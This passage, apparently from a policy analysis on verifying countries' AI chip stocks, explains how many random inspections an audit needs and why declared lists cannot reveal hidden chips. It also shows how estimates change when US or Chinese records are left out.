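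chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of entries that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a long list, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the list's length. Suppose a country declares 1 million chips in 125,000 servers of eight chips each. If 1 percent of the servers, with 10,000 chips, are missing, inspectors who check 299 entries at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing server. The table assumes that inspectors always recognise a false entry. If they recognise only half, they need about twice as many checks.

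However, an audit of a declared list can't find chips that were never on it. In the example with 1.5 million chips, all 1 million declared chips could be where the government says they are, and inspectors could check every one without learning about the other 500,000.

Inspectors looking for undeclared chips have to sample from a list the government didn't write, such as one of buildings visible from space or of serial numbers supplied by foreign manufacturers. Parshall uses data on buildings and electricity use to estimate how many American sites inspectors would have to visit for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network. In many scenarios the number is similar to the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace-safety regulator carries out each year.

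### Leaving out one party's records

Analysts can test how much an estimate depends on one government by recalculating it without any record that the government could change. The tags that give each input's original source would also need to name who could alter the figure. For example, the tag on a bank's report about Huawei would name China if the bank's only source was Huawei.

An estimate of the world's stock loses most of its evidence if it leaves out American records, because most of the total is based on Nvidia's accounts and statements. Packaging and memory capacity would still limit how many chips could exist. That limit adds little to an ordinary estimate, but it would matter much more to a Chinese negotiator who didn't trust American accounts. The limit would be far more reliable if it were based on TSMC's production records instead of the analysts' forecasts that Epoch uses.

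Without Chinese records, estimates of China's stock must rely on data about the dies, memory and factory equipment that foreign companies supplied, along with satellite images and whatever intelligence agencies know. This evidence can put an upper bound on the number of Ascend chips made with foreign parts, but it is much less useful for estimating how many were made from Chinese dies and Chinese memory. Access to SMIC's and CXMT's factories would therefore help American inspectors more than any number of new estimates based on Huawei's figures.
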